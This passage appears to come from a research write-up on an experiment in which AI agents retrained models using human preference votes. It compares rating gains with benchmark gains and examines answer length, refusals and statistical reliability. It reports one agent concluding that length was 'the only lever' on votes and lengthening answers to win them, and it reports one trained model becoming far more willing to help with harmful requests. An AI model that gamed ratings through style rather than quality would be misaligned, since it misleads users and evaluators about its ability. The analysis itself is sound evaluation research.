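In the second stage, each agent received 213 to 276 battles involving its own model, including the questions, both answers and the votes. It then had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model. The researchers did not tell the agents what patterns the votes contained.

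The new models and NVIDIA's unchanged assistant then competed on a second voting site. The gap in the table is a model's style-controlled rating minus the assistant's, and the last column gives the change in benchmark progress.

| Agent | Median answer, tokens | Gap to NVIDIA's assistant | Preference gain | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +172 | +4 |
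| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +98 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | +68 | −18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +60 | +3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | +45 | +3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | +10 | −1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | +9 | −2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +6 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | −13 | 0 |
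| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | −14 | +4 |

Eight of the ten models did better against NVIDIA's assistant than before, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Median benchmark progress rose by only 2 points. The two gains had a correlation of −0.19, so a model's gain with voters did not help predict its gain on benchmarks.

Changes in answer length tracked the preference gain more closely. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the relative change in answer length and the preference gain was 0.60 with style control, just below the threshold for statistical significance with ten models. Without style control it was 0.88, which is very unlikely to be chance.

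Some agents had noticed the pattern themselves. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before every conversation) and its training data to produce longer answers. Another used an automatic scorer to choose between versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, the scorer agreed with voters about as often as picking the longer answer did.

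The correlation between levels also weakened, from 0.72 in the first stage to 0.30 in the second. This is consistent with training on votes changing ratings for reasons largely unrelated to benchmark scores. WildBench still correlated well with human preferences, at 0.79.

Other experiments have produced preference gains without benchmark gains. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, training on arena data greatly improved a model's results with an AI judge but not its results on the MMLU exam. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preference data. After a correction for length, AI judges preferred the trained model to the original 62% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 85 rating points. Its accuracy on standard tests fell slightly.

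A developer with many more votes can probably get larger preference gains than these agents did. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained an open image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its votes along with explicit scoring rules. The model rose to second place on Arena's live leaderboard for image generation.

### The DeepSeek-trained model's longer answers

The DeepSeek-trained model ranked last in the first stage, probably because its answers were so short. Its median answer was 61 tokens, or a few sentences, and a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters. After the second stage, its median answer was more than eight times as long, and its gap to NVIDIA's assistant had shrunk from 207 points to 35. That corresponds to winning 45% of votes in a direct battle, up from 23%.

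The agent trained the model again on a broad mixture of data, repeating the winning answers from its battles 60 times, and wrote a new system prompt. The winning answers were often the opponent's and usually the longer ones, so the model had many examples of fuller answers to copy.

The gap shrank by 172 points with the correction for style and by 305 points, from 386 to 81, without it. But the correction may not have removed the whole effect of length. The researchers estimated the weight for length separately for each stage, at 0.17 in the first and 0.39 in the second, or about 29 and 68 rating points per standard deviation. The first estimate was uncertain, with a margin of error that included zero. If that estimate was too low, the correction did not compensate the model enough for its short answers in the first stage, which would make its later gain look too big.

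Some scores rose by more than the median benchmark gain of 4 points. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, rose from 14.9% to 26.9%, about 21 more problems out of 175, and its WildBench score rose by nearly ten points. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 23.0% to 20.3%. So the model did get better at some things, and a person who asks for a program or an explanation is right to prefer a complete answer to a fragment. But it is still far behind NVIDIA's assistant in capability, having closed only 45% of the gap on the benchmarks, although their ratings differ by only 35 points.

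The Astra-trained model changed in the opposite way. It had the largest benchmark gain, from 76% to 87% of the distance to NVIDIA's assistant, mainly because it followed precise instructions better. Its agent had rewritten 76 answers from the battles to correct them, and afterwards the model's answers were about 40% shorter. The model stayed close to NVIDIA's assistant with style control, but without it the gap grew from 21 points to 93.

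The researchers later ran a short extra round with these two models and NVIDIA's assistant. The DeepSeek-trained model beat the Astra-trained one 18 to 10, although it had improved only about half as much on the benchmarks. Two equally popular models would produce a split that uneven by chance about one time in five, so the result doesn't establish that voters preferred the DeepSeek-trained model, but it in no way reflects the large difference on the benchmarks.

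### A gain at the same length

Longer answers cannot fully explain the gains. The model trained by an agent built on StepFun's Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its median answer stayed at about 320 tokens. The agent tried about 75 training runs, using data and exercises based on the battles, and kept the best one.

The voters may have liked something the benchmarks don't measure. Across the experiment, agents used the battles to find incomplete answers, needless refusals, repetition and answers that broke off early. Fixing these faults makes an assistant more pleasant and useful, but it may not change its score on a multiple-choice exam.

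The Step-trained model's 98-point gain is weaker evidence than it appears, though. In the first stage, a quarter of its answers were under 150 characters. If the agent fixed those, the worst answers could have become longer without changing the median length. Some of the gain may also be chance. Measured against the average model on each site instead of NVIDIA's assistant, the model's rating rose by 58 points, from 934 to 992, and the margins of error for the two ratings overlap.

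### More harmful help from one model

The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters, but it also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. The ratings alone would not have shown this change. StrongREJECT tests models on 313 harmful requests, and an AI judge scores how much useful help they give, so a lower score is safer. The model's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5, above the untrained base model's 16.9.

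Its agent, which ran on MiniMax M3.1 Flash, trained on the model's own answers to public chat prompts and math problems rather than on the votes, so human feedback cannot be the direct cause. Many kinds of training can weaken a model's refusals, and the agents' instructions did not mention safety. The DeepSeek-trained model became safer on the same test, its score falling from 12.2 to 1.2, even though its new system prompt included an instruction never to refuse a harmless request.

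The MiniMax-trained model also had by far the largest benchmark loss, 18 points, much of it due to the format of its answers. On GPQA Diamond, 80 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required final line in the first stage, and 1,435 in the second. Its score there fell from 48.3% to 4.7%, though its scientific knowledge may not have declined. Its score for following precise instructions also fell, from 25.0% to 16.3%, which is a more genuine loss of ability.

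### How reliable the measured gains are

The correlation of −0.19 comes from only ten models, so by a standard approximation the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. Excluding the MiniMax-trained model, which had a formatting problem, brings the estimate close to zero. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that preference gains and benchmark gains are strongly correlated, but a moderate correlation is still possible.

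Gains are also harder to measure than levels, because each one combines the errors of two measurements. Random error pulls a correlation toward zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(q₁ × q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of the variation in each measure that are not due to chance. The published margins of error suggest that chance accounts for about a third of the variation in the preference gains. Most of the benchmark gains were only a few points, so chance may account for half of their variation or more. If it accounts for half, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.35. This shrinkage could hide a moderate relationship, but it would not turn a positive correlation negative without further chance error.

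The finding that eight of ten models improved with voters is uncertain because all ten gains depend on the rating of NVIDIA's assistant, which joined the first site only on the third of four days. Its first-stage rating has a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200, and an overestimate of only 28 points would eliminate the median gain. Such an error would shift all ten gains equally, so it would not affect their correlation with the benchmarks.

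The second site also had different questions, which affected answer length and may have affected what voters valued. The agents also received three more days of training along with the votes, and no agent received the extra time without votes. The closest comparison is the MiniMax agent, which had its battles but did not train on them. Its model still had the third-largest preference gain, so at least some of the improvement with voters may have come from the extra training alone.
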